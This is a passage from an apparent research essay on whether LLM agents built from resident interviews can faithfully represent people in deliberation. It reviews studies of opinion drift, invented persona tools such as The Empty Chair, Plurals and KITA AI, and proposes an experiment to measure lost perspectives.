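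Jang and colleagues' agents seem to have drifted, since many switched sides without seeing anyone else's messages. They had only a side to take and a few facts about a person, while Flechtner's agents had a full paragraph of reasons and an instruction to be consistent. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results, though the topics and models differed too.

If so, how far a view drifts depends partly on the stored representation and on how often the agent sees it. An agent that reads the resident's interview once and then reads 20 messages from other agents is exposed to more and more text that moves it away from her views. Repeating her position, reasons and conditions in the prompt before each turn would take little extra computation, and even a one-line reminder helped in Jang and colleagues' study.

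### Adding perspectives that nobody in the room holds

Three systems use invented perspectives to broaden a discussion rather than to represent particular people. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tried one in a three-day assembly of 19 students on making a university campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered, and most already cared about the environment. The software transcribed their conversation, invented three people the decisions might affect, and wrote what each would object to or find missing.

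Common personas were owners of small local businesses and staff who would have to carry out the plans. While drafting questions for a panel of experts, the students discussed whether to take a persona's concerns into account. One group then asked whether smaller institutions could afford sustainable practices, and another asked how the university's policies might affect nearby shops.

Students rated the tool highest for starting discussion about missing perspectives, with an average of 6.16 on what appears to be a seven-point scale. They rated the questions it wrote lowest, at 5.42, and some found them too general or redundant. One student praised the personas' life stories for making the problems feel real. Another feared the tool could be "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices" and wanted it to list missing points without attaching them to a person.

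The second student's suggestion seems better for a public consultation because a list of points doesn't imply who holds them. A shopkeeper persona with a name and a biography can seem to speak for all shopkeepers, and no actual business owner checked what this one said. Students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but Fulay and Roy don't attribute the change to the tool because the students had spent time in other discussions before using it.

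People still did the deliberating in *The Empty Chair*, but *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) describes software that simulates the whole group. It can turn the demographic details and political stances of a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a large voter survey, into a persona for an agent. The user decides which agents see each other's messages and how the agents should combine those messages. For example, a housing charity could have a simulated group improve its case for a homeless shelter.

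In three experiments, members of the intended audience chose the simulated groups' output over text from a single prompt in 75% of trials. They judged the finished text and did not use the software. Their preference suggests that simulated feedback can make a message more appealing, but a text can appeal to conservatives even if no agent represented a conservative accurately. Ashkinaze and colleagues say their system was inspired by human deliberation and is not meant to replace it.

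*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai et al., 2026) addresses the loss of disagreement more directly. Its system, designed around needs expressed by UN stakeholders, invents people affected by a policy and gives each a set of values. In the debate, agents must quote the argument they object to, and they concede any objection they leave unanswered. If the agents don't converge, the system reports the remaining positions with the reasons for each, and assesses them by several standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

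Reporting disagreement removes one reason for agents to give in, and a city could use the same format with real residents' agents. But the format can only preserve differences present at the start, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues point out that later stages cannot recover a voice missing from the list. They report no user study, and they warn that the results carry the models' biases and do not amount to consulting the population.

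### Testing agents built from interviews

Flechtner sees his results as evidence against systems in which agents stand in for citizens, including Habermolt. He would limit language models to supporting roles, such as translating, summarising information and prompting people to reflect. His evidence is a good reason not to treat a discussion among uninstructed agents as a substitute for an assembly. It is much weaker evidence about agents that represent particular people, because none of his agents worked from an interview. Most had no one's views to represent, and the rest had a paragraph about a cluster. He also limits his claims to off-the-shelf models with ordinary prompts. It is therefore still unknown whether well-elicited views would survive discussion.

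An experiment could test this with 200 residents in 40 groups of five. Each resident's agent would interview them about the driving charge, and the resident would then fill in a survey, rating a list of considerations and ranking the policies. The agent would fill in the same survey as it predicts the resident would, without seeing the resident's answers. The five agents in each group would then discuss the charge and fill in the survey again. Afterwards, the five residents would discuss the charge themselves, without having seen their agents' discussion, and fill in the survey again.

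Surveying the agents before they talk is essential for telling apart differences in views that the interviews failed to capture and differences that were lost in discussion. Suppose the spread starts at 19 among the residents and 15 among their agents, then falls to 18 and 11 after each group holds its own discussion. Four points were missing before any agent spoke, and the agents' discussion removed another four, compared with one in the residents' discussion. Better interviews might recover the first four points but would not necessarily prevent the second loss.

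Spread is an average for the group, so it would not change if two agents swapped positions. Researchers should also compare each agent's final answers with those of the resident it represents, and check whether the resident's most important reason still appears in the agent's last message. If the resident's agent still opposes the charge but no longer mentions the five o'clock shift, it has lost her perspective even though it kept her ranking.

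A few extra conditions would help explain any loss. Some agents could get only a resident's demographic details, to show what the interview adds. Others could see only their own messages, as in Jang and colleagues' study, to separate drift from persuasion. A third set could reread the resident's main points before each turn. The researchers should also record how the model answers the survey when it represents no one. If the agents move closer to those answers during discussion, while the residents move in a different direction in their own discussion, the model's view has replaced the residents' views.
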